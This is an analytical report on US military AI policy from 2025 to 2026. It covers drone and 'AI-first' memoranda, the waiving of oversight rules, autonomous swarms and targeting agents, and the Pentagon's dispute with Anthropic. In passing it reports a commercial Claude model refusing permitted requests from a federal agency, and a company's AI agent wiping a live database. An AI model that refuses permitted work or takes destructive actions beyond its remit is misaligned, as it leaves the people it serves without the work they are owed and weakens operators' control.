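| 10 July 2025 | Colonels and Navy captains gain authority to buy and test |
| 1 September 2025 | The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force set up experimental drone units |
| 8 October 2025 | The services designate at least three national ranges for drone training |
| 1 January 2026 | The Defense Contract Management Agency takes over the list of approved drones |
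| End of 2026 | Every squad has cheap, expendable drones, with units in the Indo-Pacific first |
| 2027 | Major training events include drones |
| End of 2027 | The United States achieves "domain dominance" in small drones |

A notice from the Defense Innovation Unit, which kept the approved list, confirms that the transfer to the contract agency began. The Pentagon also asked industry for more than 300,000 drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. Klare (2025) pointed out in *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* that these cheap drones were half of a plan that also included smaller numbers of expensive uncrewed combat vehicles.

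Most of this concerned purchasing, and drones that soldiers fly by hand raise few questions about machine speed. The memorandum was fairly cautious about autonomy. It let colonels test small autonomous drones only if the drones were non-lethal and the tests took place in controlled environments, in coordination with the base commander. It did not mention Directive 3000.09, so a drone that chose its own targets still needed approval from senior officials or a waiver.

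Hegseth's wish for constant updates is harder to reconcile with the directive. He wanted units to be able to change drone software within hours, after an automated security check and quick approval from a commander. He also wanted each day's data to feed "nightly model retraining". Someone would have to judge whether each night's retraining had changed an autonomous weapon enough to require a new senior review. The memorandum does not assign that job, and it rates contracting officers and programme executives on their speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness. The problem would arise with a swarm that hunts tanks by itself, but hardly at all with drones whose operators pick every target, since these skip the senior review anyway.

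Hegseth wrote that with drones advancing so fast, "our major risk is risk-avoidance". That may well be right for a cheap quadcopter. If it fails in training, the unit loses a few thousand dollars at most and learns something, whereas a squad without drones may lose soldiers in battle. The reasoning applies poorly to a destroyer's missile defences, where a wrong shot could do far more harm.

### What the Action Plan asked of the Pentagon

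The plan that Trump had ordered in January came out on 23 July. Its recommendations on defence, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begin with a sentence that has two halves. The United States must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to keep its military lead, and it must also ensure that its use of AI is "secure and reliable". The plan then recommends that the Pentagon:

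- identify the skills it needs to use AI at scale and train people in them
- set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems
- list the tasks it most wants to automate and, once AI can do one, move it to AI permanently
- arrange priority access to private computing power for use in a national emergency
- turn the Senior Military Colleges into centres of AI research and teaching.

The plan calls these items "recommended policy actions" and sets no deadlines for them. They cover office work as well as combat, and none requires the Pentagon to give a weapon more autonomy. A separate passage recommends regularly comparing how far the security agencies of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI, and adjusting the Pentagon's own efforts accordingly. This would make competition over adoption a regular part of Pentagon planning, but the passage does not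 recommend comparing how safely each country uses AI.

DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) led with the proving ground. The facility could help the military find errors before it deploys a system. But the plan only requires the Pentagon to begin by working out the facility's technical, geographic, security and funding needs. The plan also came out eight weeks after Hegseth cut the office that oversees weapons tests.

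The plan's most cautious passage is about research. It says that experts often cannot explain why an advanced AI model gave a particular answer, which makes such systems hard to predict and hard to use in defence or anywhere else "where lives are at stake". It recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, lead work on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), control (keeping it within limits that people set) and robustness (here, keeping it working when an enemy feeds it misleading data). The plan also tells the Pentagon to "continue to refine" its guides to responsible AI, so in July 2025 the White House still expected the department to use them.

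This research could reduce accidental escalation. A more robust system aboard the destroyer in the South China Sea might have recognized a stalled drone instead of classifying it as an attack. On the Chinese frigate, however, the software did what its officers had set it to do, and the officers misjudged how Washington would react.

The plan's three main parts never discuss escalation between states. The word "escalating" appears once, describing demand for electricity, and "stability" refers to the power grid. Nuclear weapons come up only as something AI might help others build. The plan does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgment over the use of force, although "autonomous drones" appear as a manufacturing opportunity. It mentions a "significant conflict" when discussing whether the Pentagon will have enough computing power to fight it. The public text of NSM-25 had also left escalation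 off its list of nine risks, so the omission was less of a change than it may seem.

### Priorities and chatbots at the end of the year

In November 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, cut the Pentagon's list of critical technology areas from fourteen to six, arguing that having fourteen priorities meant having none. The six were applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information dominance, directed energy, and hypersonics. The list guides research and spending but does not regulate weapons. Biden's Pentagon had called its AI priority "Trusted AI and Autonomy", and the change to "applied AI" suggests a shift in emphasis from trust to use.

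On 9 December Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's roughly three million troops, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini for Government was the first. The Action Plan had similarly recommended that all federal employees whose work could benefit from advanced language models have access to them, along with training.

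Using a chatbot to draft a supply request has little to do with escalation, but a staff officer might also use one to summarize reports or compare courses of action, which is decision support. The launch therefore gave staff across the department a form of AI that the weapons policy barely addresses.

### Rules and tone by December 2025

None of these orders cancelled any of the eight commitments Biden left in place. The rules that did change mostly covered buying and operating small drones. The only new checks on autonomous weapons came from Congress. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the senior review. According to Senator Warren's office, the act also requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do the work the law assigns it.

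The staff cuts left in place the rules requiring the Pentagon to test weapons and assess the danger to civilians, but they weakened its ability to follow them. By December, it had far fewer people to do this work.

The tone had changed most in how officials described delay. Biden's officials had also wanted speed, but they usually made it conditional on safety. The Action Plan kept a version of that condition by calling for secure and reliable AI. Hegseth's drone memorandum treated caution as the main danger, though only for small drones. In January 2026 he extended that view to all military AI.

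## January 2026: the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum ordering the whole Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wrote that "speed wins" because military AI is a race. The Department of War (2026) issued the memorandum as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, with a classified annex. Three days later Hegseth presented the strategy at SpaceX's site in Texas (*Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). The memorandum covers every use of AI in the department, from paperwork to weapons, whereas each of his 2025 orders had dealt with one kind of equipment or one office.

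### How the memorandum rewards speed

Hegseth began with seven "pace-setting projects", three for combat, two for intelligence and two for office work. Each has one leader, who must show progress every month to Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The troops or staff who would use each product had six months, until 9 July 2026, to give a first demonstration.

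Every service, command and agency in the department had to choose at least three projects of its own within 30 days. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the strategy, ranks these "by speed and impact". It also reports each month on the "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" of the seven leading projects. Hegseth defined neither term. The first presumably measures how soon new software reaches its users, and the second how long those users take to act on information.

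Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it affects their missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. This gives managers a reason to release software early and little reason to test it for another month. None of these measures expressly covers errors, such as labeling a harmless vehicle as a target, although the office could include them under "impact".

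Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The services can't easily meet that deadline, because they routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, adds that the Army needs a separate assessment for each setting in which it uses a system, and that one service doesn't formally recognize another's test results. Although a newer model may well make fewer mistakes, troops must learn again where it fails, and frequent replacement gives them little time to do so.

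To clear such obstacles, Hegseth told Michael to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board. The board may waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules not imposed by an act of Congress, and refer other problems upwards for a quick decision. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" included testing, certification, data sharing, contracting and hiring. In the speech he called the board a "SWAT team" and told staff who wanted to block progress that they could work somewhere else. Lopez described this part of the plan as "eliminating naysayers" in the Pentagon's own news report, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

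The Board has critics on both sides. Courtney thinks it is too slow because it deals with each obstacle only after it appears. He proposes a standing certification process that all the services would accept. *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that the memorandum turns oversight from a basic requirement into a negotiable exception, while the Pentagon loses the procurement staff who would have to judge those exceptions. A standing process would partly answer both complaints, since it could be quick without depending on waivers.

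Congress had already imposed some checks that the Board cannot override. As Courtney explains, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a department-wide policy on the security and governance of AI. It also requires the department to set up a team by June 2026 that will develop standards for testing AI models and principles for their ethical use.

### Swarms, agents, simulations and deterrence

Swarm Forge brings combat units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026) reports that the office asked companies to bring at least four drones to a trial in June. The drones had to fly together and autonomously complete a whole mission, such as surveillance or finding and striking a target. They also had to cope with jamming and keep working if one was lost. The office wanted successful designs ready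 for military units within 90 days.

Operators were to intervene as little as possible, although the swarm would remain under "meaningful human command". That phrase differs from the standard in Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and DefenseScoop's account does not define it. The office also wanted "in-field learning", which would allow the software's confidence threshold for classifying an object to change during a mission. Such a threshold could determine whether the destroyer in the South China Sea fires at a 10 per cent chance of attack or waits for 50 per cent.

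Cameron Stanley, head of the Chief Digital and AI Office, called Swarm Forge "semi-autonomous" in testimony to Congress in May (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). If operators select every target, the label is right and the swarm does not need the senior review. Otherwise it needs both approvals, and 90 days is a short time to get them. Learning in the field would raise the same problem as the nightly retraining in the drone memorandum.

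Agent Network covers decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Its agents are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, they continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon promises rigorous testing and says the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. That makes it decision support, which Directive 3000.09 does not appear to cover.

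Commanders may still struggle to check options that arrive so fast. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, a word or fragment of a word. Sikka argues that if a task needs more computation than the model's tokens allow, the model will make things up. This objection is weaker when an agent hands a calculation to ordinary software, but choosing between targets usually involves more than calculation.

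A second worry is the number of agents to oversee. A defence intelligence official who does not work on Agent Network told Washington Technology that tracking how every agent in the department performs was a major challenge and that governing them all would be nearly impossible. In the same article, Illia Pashkov, who runs a technology company, says he has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. Officers who save that much time will find it hard to spend days checking the results. Pashkov also cites a company whose agent wiped a live database.

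Ender's Foundry uses data from live exercises to build simulations in which people and AI can practise tactics. These could help to prevent escalation if, for example, engineers ran the destroyer's encounter thousands of times and found that shooting down a falling drone often starts a fight with the frigate. But they would learn this only if the simulation included the frigate's response, and Hegseth asked for one that would keep the United States "ahead of AI-enabled adversaries". In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026), who are at the Pentagon's National Defense University but don't write on its behalf, recommend that wargames examine how AI changes the perception of threats and the pace of decisions, since both affect escalation. They also warn that pressure to adopt AI quickly can reduce tolerance for thorough evaluation.

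Project Grant is the project most directly connected with escalation, and its description is the vaguest. Hegseth wants to move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This may mean varying the movements of American forces and using AI to interpret an opponent's reactions, instead of keeping ships and aircraft in fixed places and guessing at their effect. Stanley told Congress that Indo-Pacific Command co-leads the project, so China is a likely subject. A commander who understood Chinese reactions well might avoid escalating by mistake. But constantly changing pressure could make American intentions harder for Chinese officers to interpret, which would raise the risk of accidental escalation.

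Of the other three projects, Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The plan is for GenAI.mil, which Hegseth launched in December, to offer commercial models at every classification level, and for Enterprise Agents to produce a method for building office agents quickly and securely.

### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth's central judgment in the memorandum is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though he does not explain what he means by "alignment".

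AI researchers use "alignment" for making a system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. If the sentence uses the word that way, Hegseth accepts that some military AI will behave in ways its users did not want. Officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and there is good evidence for this second meaning. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth orders officials to make existing policy "align" with his instructions. In the speech, just before he compared the risks of moving too slowly with "the impacts of imperfect alignment", he complained about committees that take months or years.

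For a targeting system, the two meanings have similar consequences. Under the first, a commander uses software that sometimes recommends targets he would not want to hit. Under the second, he receives the software before every office has agreed it is ready, and the testers or lawyers might still be objecting. In both cases, the software may not have been tested on a drone that stalls and falls.

Hegseth offers little evidence for his judgment. He expects AI to redefine military affairs over the next decade, observes that commercial models are improving fast, and concludes from this that the United States is in a race. In the public text, he does not name a rival, estimate anyone's lead, or compare the consequences of a delay with those of an error.

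Stanley testified in May that the Pentagon's Maven system and its data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets since February in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the statement he said the time needed to coordinate targeting had gone from "weeks to hours", perhaps because he was measuring a different step. The figures support the claim that AI makes targeting faster, but they do not show how often it was wrong. If 1 per cent of the targets were misidentified, American forces struck more than 130 targets by mistake. The campaign also does not show how China would respond to such a mistake.

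Hegseth's judgment has some merit, because it concerns *imperfect* alignment, and a force that waited for a complex weapon to be flawless would never field it. Directive 3000.09 itself requires only that failures be reduced to "acceptable levels". But he applies one answer to the whole department, although the harm from an error can range from an hour's lost work, for software that drafts supply requests, to a war, for a missile defence system near a Chinese frigate.

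The memorandum relies on learning from mistakes, with feedback "within days not years". That works when a drone crashes on a test range, where the failure is obvious. But a strike on the wrong building may look like a success on a commander's screen, and by January the Pentagon had lost many of the staff who helped to detect such mistakes. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the first mistake could do its damage before anyone learned from it.

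### "Responsible AI" and "any lawful use"

Since 2020 the Pentagon had asked for AI that was responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In his speech, Hegseth defined "responsible AI" more narrowly, as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law. He said the days of "equitable AI" were gone. He did not mention traceability, or the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, which was part of "governable".

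He did not formally withdraw the 2020 principles either, and they remained in Directive 3000.09. Programme managers in February 2026 therefore had two definitions to work from. These can conflict in practice, because software may produce accurate output and still be hard to stop.

The memorandum forbids models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful. Hegseth gave Stanley's office until 9 April to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which buyers must treat as a primary criterion. *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that the memorandum gives contracting officers no method for judging whether a model meets this criterion.

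Another order in the same section has larger consequences for weapons. Hegseth told the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. Commercial AI companies usually publish policies that forbid certain uses of their models, and Hegseth wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

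The case for the clause is that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that commanders need to know a tool will work when they need it. But "lawful" is a looser limit than it may sound, because Directive 3000.09 is policy, not law. Under such a clause, a supplier could not refuse to support an autonomous weapon merely because the weapon breached the directive, and the Pentagon could change the directive without asking the supplier.

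Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, predicts that the clause will clash with common commercial safety rules and suggests that companies may need a separate product strategy for military customers. *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that the clause shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. The government would then need enough testers and lawyers to manage that risk, but Hegseth made cuts to the testing office in 2025.

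By February the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over autonomous weapons. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their AI on classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026) describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". This resembles the wording Hegseth ordered, but the press release does not prove that the contracts contain it.

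Finally, Hegseth told Stanley's office to make all existing guidance on AI agree with the memorandum, but set no deadline. The order plainly covers documents such as the 2021 memorandum on responsible AI. It could also lead to a proposal to amend Directive 3000.09, although only Hegseth or his deputy could replace the directive.

### The two companion memoranda

On the same day, Hegseth signed a second memorandum, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (Department of War, 2026). It makes Michael the Pentagon's only chief technology officer and replaces three innovation councils with one group that he chairs. Six organizations now come under his leadership, including the Chief Digital and AI Office and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Hegseth also ordered officials to revise all "charters, directives, manuals, and memoranda" to match.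 War on the Rocks, a defence publication, warned that such reforms could weaken the industrial base unless the Pentagon filled gaps in the plans.

The reorganization gives Michael competing responsibilities. He receives the monthly speed reports and sets up the Barrier Removal Board. Under Directive 3000.09, he is also one of the three officials who must approve most autonomous weapons before a company or service formally develops them, and either of the other two can still refuse.

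The third memorandum, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), came from the deputy secretary's office. It restructures Advana, the Pentagon's main data platform. Holland & Knight explains that one part becomes a War Data Platform that supplies data to AI agents, a second supports financial audits, and a third moves existing applications to the new system. The memorandum contains little about weapons directly, but how well targeting agents work depends on the data they receive. Under the AI strategy, anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days.

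### Could the Board waive Directive 3000.09?

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so on a literal reading it is one of the "non-statutory requirements" that the Barrier Removal Board may waive. Hegseth could give the Board that power because he outranks the deputy secretary responsible for issuing the directive. He did not mention the directive in the memorandum or the speech, so it is unclear whether the Board may waive it.

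There is a good argument that the Board lacks the power to waive the directive's requirements. The directive already has a waiver procedure, controlled by the deputy secretary, and a general order about "blockers" would be an odd way to replace such a specific rule. That procedure also leaves the human-judgment standard in force, whereas the January memorandum sets no such limit on the Board.

Congress might not learn of a waiver by the Board. The version of the notification rule in AGORA requires the defense secretary to report "any waiver under" the directive within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Pentagon lawyers could argue that the Board acts under the January memorandum instead, so its waivers need not be reported. The wording allows that reading, though it would be strained because the rule is meant to keep Congress informed.

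Outsiders would have trouble finding out what had happened. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for it, or officials had waived it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported in June that the department had been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive and to which weapons. By then Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, a more direct way to change its requirements than a series of waivers.

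### What the Pentagon had delivered by July

In May Stanley told Congress that his office had launched all seven projects. The Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network, one of the seven, in June, so "launched" did not always mean that commanders had a product to use. Hegseth's test was a demonstration by users before 9 July. The official statements and *Agent Network*, a summary from around that time by the Potomac Officers Club, a trade group, show uneven progress.

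| Project | Progress reported by about July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | The AI office chose 25 companies for a trial in Florida in June; the summary gives no result |
| Agent Network | The Pentagon launched it in June with the Pacific, Southern and European commands |
| Ender's Foundry | Description of the simulation work, but no result |
| Open Arsenal | Aims only |
| Project Grant | Aims, and Indo-Pacific Command as a co-leader |
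| GenAI.mil | 1.2 million users by April, with models from Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| Enterprise Agents | Aims only, although GenAI.mil users had built many agents |

In an earlier swarm demonstration in Florida, troops sent four drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. That was on 8 January, the day before Hegseth signed the memorandum, so it can't be credited to the strategy.

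GenAI.mil was the clearest success. All the services except the Coast Guard had made it their standard platform for generative AI. Stanley reported more than 60,000 agents on it. According to Potomac Officers Club, an unnamed Pentagon source told Breaking Defense there were over 100,000. The two may have counted different tools, or agents at different stages. Stanley also said that the platform had trained more than 30,000 people, about one for every forty users. Some of the others may have learned elsewhere, but the ratio is a reason to doubt that most users had been taught when to distrust an agent's answer.

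Some Pentagon staff were working on this problem. In April, Robert Malpass, a deputy to Stanley, praised the office's testers for their work on how to judge the safety and reliability of tasks that involve AI. Neither Stanley's testimony nor the June announcement includes an error rate for Agent Network, the project that will offer targets to commanders.

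## February to June 2026: the dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, accepted most of what the Pentagon wanted under Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause but refused to drop its bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides first argued about this in private contract talks. By mid-March 2026, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a national security risk, and the company had gone to court.

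### From contract talks to a government-wide ban

The terms on which the Pentagon used Claude had always contained the two limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With the limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

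That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording from 4 December. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

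On 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede". He pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

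Trump announced the ban on Truth Social the next afternoon and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to apply the risk label. He also barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his order would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its own payroll.

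Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. They relied on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before, in which he described Anthropic as hostile and the risk as unacceptable. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

The Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

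### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's main argument was about democratic authority. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that bind them, but nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier can forbid a lawful operation, Hegseth wrote, it gains "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The problem would grow with the number of suppliers, because a commander using several AI tools for one strike would have to check what each company allowed.

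Pentagon officials also feared that Claude could fail troops in combat. In a declaration to the California court, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to a limit. A ship's crew with a minute to stop a missile would not have time for that call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

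An Anthropic executive had heightened this fear by questioning the use of Claude in a military operation, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Press reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

The fear is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. According to the California judgment, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company did to stop it. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, change a model after delivery or switch it off. If an officer had broken one of the two limits, the Pentagon would have breached a contract, but Anthropic could not have intervened.

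A more realistic worry is that the model itself might refuse an order. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The Pentagon uses a separate version, Claude Gov, and both the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. Testing should catch many such refusals, but it cannot rule out all of them.

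### Anthropic's case

Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered to help it move to another supplier. He objected to fully autonomous weapons on practical grounds, writing that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He supported the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

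The company that trains a model is likely to know where it fails, but Amodei gave no error rates in his statement. Directive 3000.09 also already required realistic testing and senior review for most autonomous weapons, and a model as unreliable as he described should have failed those checks. There was less reason to rely on them in February 2026 than a year earlier, however, because Hegseth had since cut the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half and ordered a board to waive internal rules.

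Amodei's second argument was that "lawful" is too loose a limit where the law has not kept up with AI. His example was surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The limit is similarly loose for weapons, because the Pentagon can rewrite the directive that contains the main rules on autonomy. The best reply is that Congress, not a company, should fill such gaps. But Congress had not done so by the week in February when Anthropic had to decide what to sign.

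### Two laws and two opposite rulings

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the defence title of the US Code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
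| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate technology so as to disrupt or affect how it works |
| First ruling | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin blocks the designation, the ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | 8 April: the court leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin finds the designation unlawful | 25 September: the court upholds the designation, 2–1 |
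| Latest step | Lin's judgment blocks the designation permanently | 18 November: the government opposes a rehearing |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial activity with the company. His department had also broken its own rules, which require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael made the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

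Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). RedState, a conservative news site, reports that he reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse some tasks. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law does not require bad intent. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The court found that it was, citing the refused requests at a federal agency and Anthropic's reported objection to a military operation. These appear to be the same two episodes that Lin had found unpersuasive.

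Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws, but in practice the Pentagon won, since one valid designation was enough to keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority thought it was enough to uphold the designation that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, supply altered updates.

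The same could be said of any company that trains AI models, so the ruling may affect many companies besides Anthropic. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

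On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government replied that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in force.

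Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record, and according to RedState's account of the September ruling, Anthropic permitted weapons development. Michael also said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". The Pentagon had, however, used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed.

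### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The litigation shows the other suppliers' terms only indirectly. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had "never raised" such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. His view should be discounted somewhat because he was judging a rival that had just gained from his company's loss.

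Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for similar limits on military use of its Gemini models. The Pentagon's May agreements on classified networks covered both Google and xAI, according to Harris and Cho. The agreements were for "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused.

A useful test of a supplier's limit is whether it would still bind the Pentagon after a change to Directive 3000.09. A contract that says the Pentagon will follow the law and its own policies fails, because the limit changes with the policy. A fixed ban on running autonomous weapons would pass, and so might software that makes a model refuse such a task, if the Pentagon could not remove it. Neither the May announcement nor Hegseth's account of the other suppliers gives evidence of such a term, so Google and xAI appear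 to have added nothing to existing Pentagon policy. OpenAI's safety layer could be an exception, depending on who controls it. But if it makes the model refuse military tasks, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning might allow the Pentagon to treat it as a supply chain risk.

The D.C. Circuit lists some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, among those who filed briefs supporting the company.

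### What the limit did for human control

The government could cancel any of its own commitments on military AI, but the Pentagon could not remove Anthropic's limit without the company's consent. The limit therefore gave some protection against a future official who wanted to weaken the government's rules.

The limit offered narrow protection because it covered only Anthropic's models and only fully autonomous weapons. Claude could still recommend targets for an officer to approve, and Anthropic could not detect a breach. The Pentagon already used Claude for operational planning and intelligence analysis, among other things, and these uses were never in dispute.

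Without such a limit, human control depends on the law and on Pentagon policy, chiefly the directive that Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite in June. According to Just Security, on a natural reading the military does not currently authorize fully autonomous offensive weapons, but the Pentagon has never directly said that it isn't deploying any.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in February that the department did not want to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Common Dreams. This resembles Anthropic's limit but commits the department to much less. If a commander chooses to launch a swarm that hunts tanks by itself, that choice counts as human involvement. Anthropic's terms would probably have barred the use of Claude in such a swarm, because the swarm's software would select and engage the targets.

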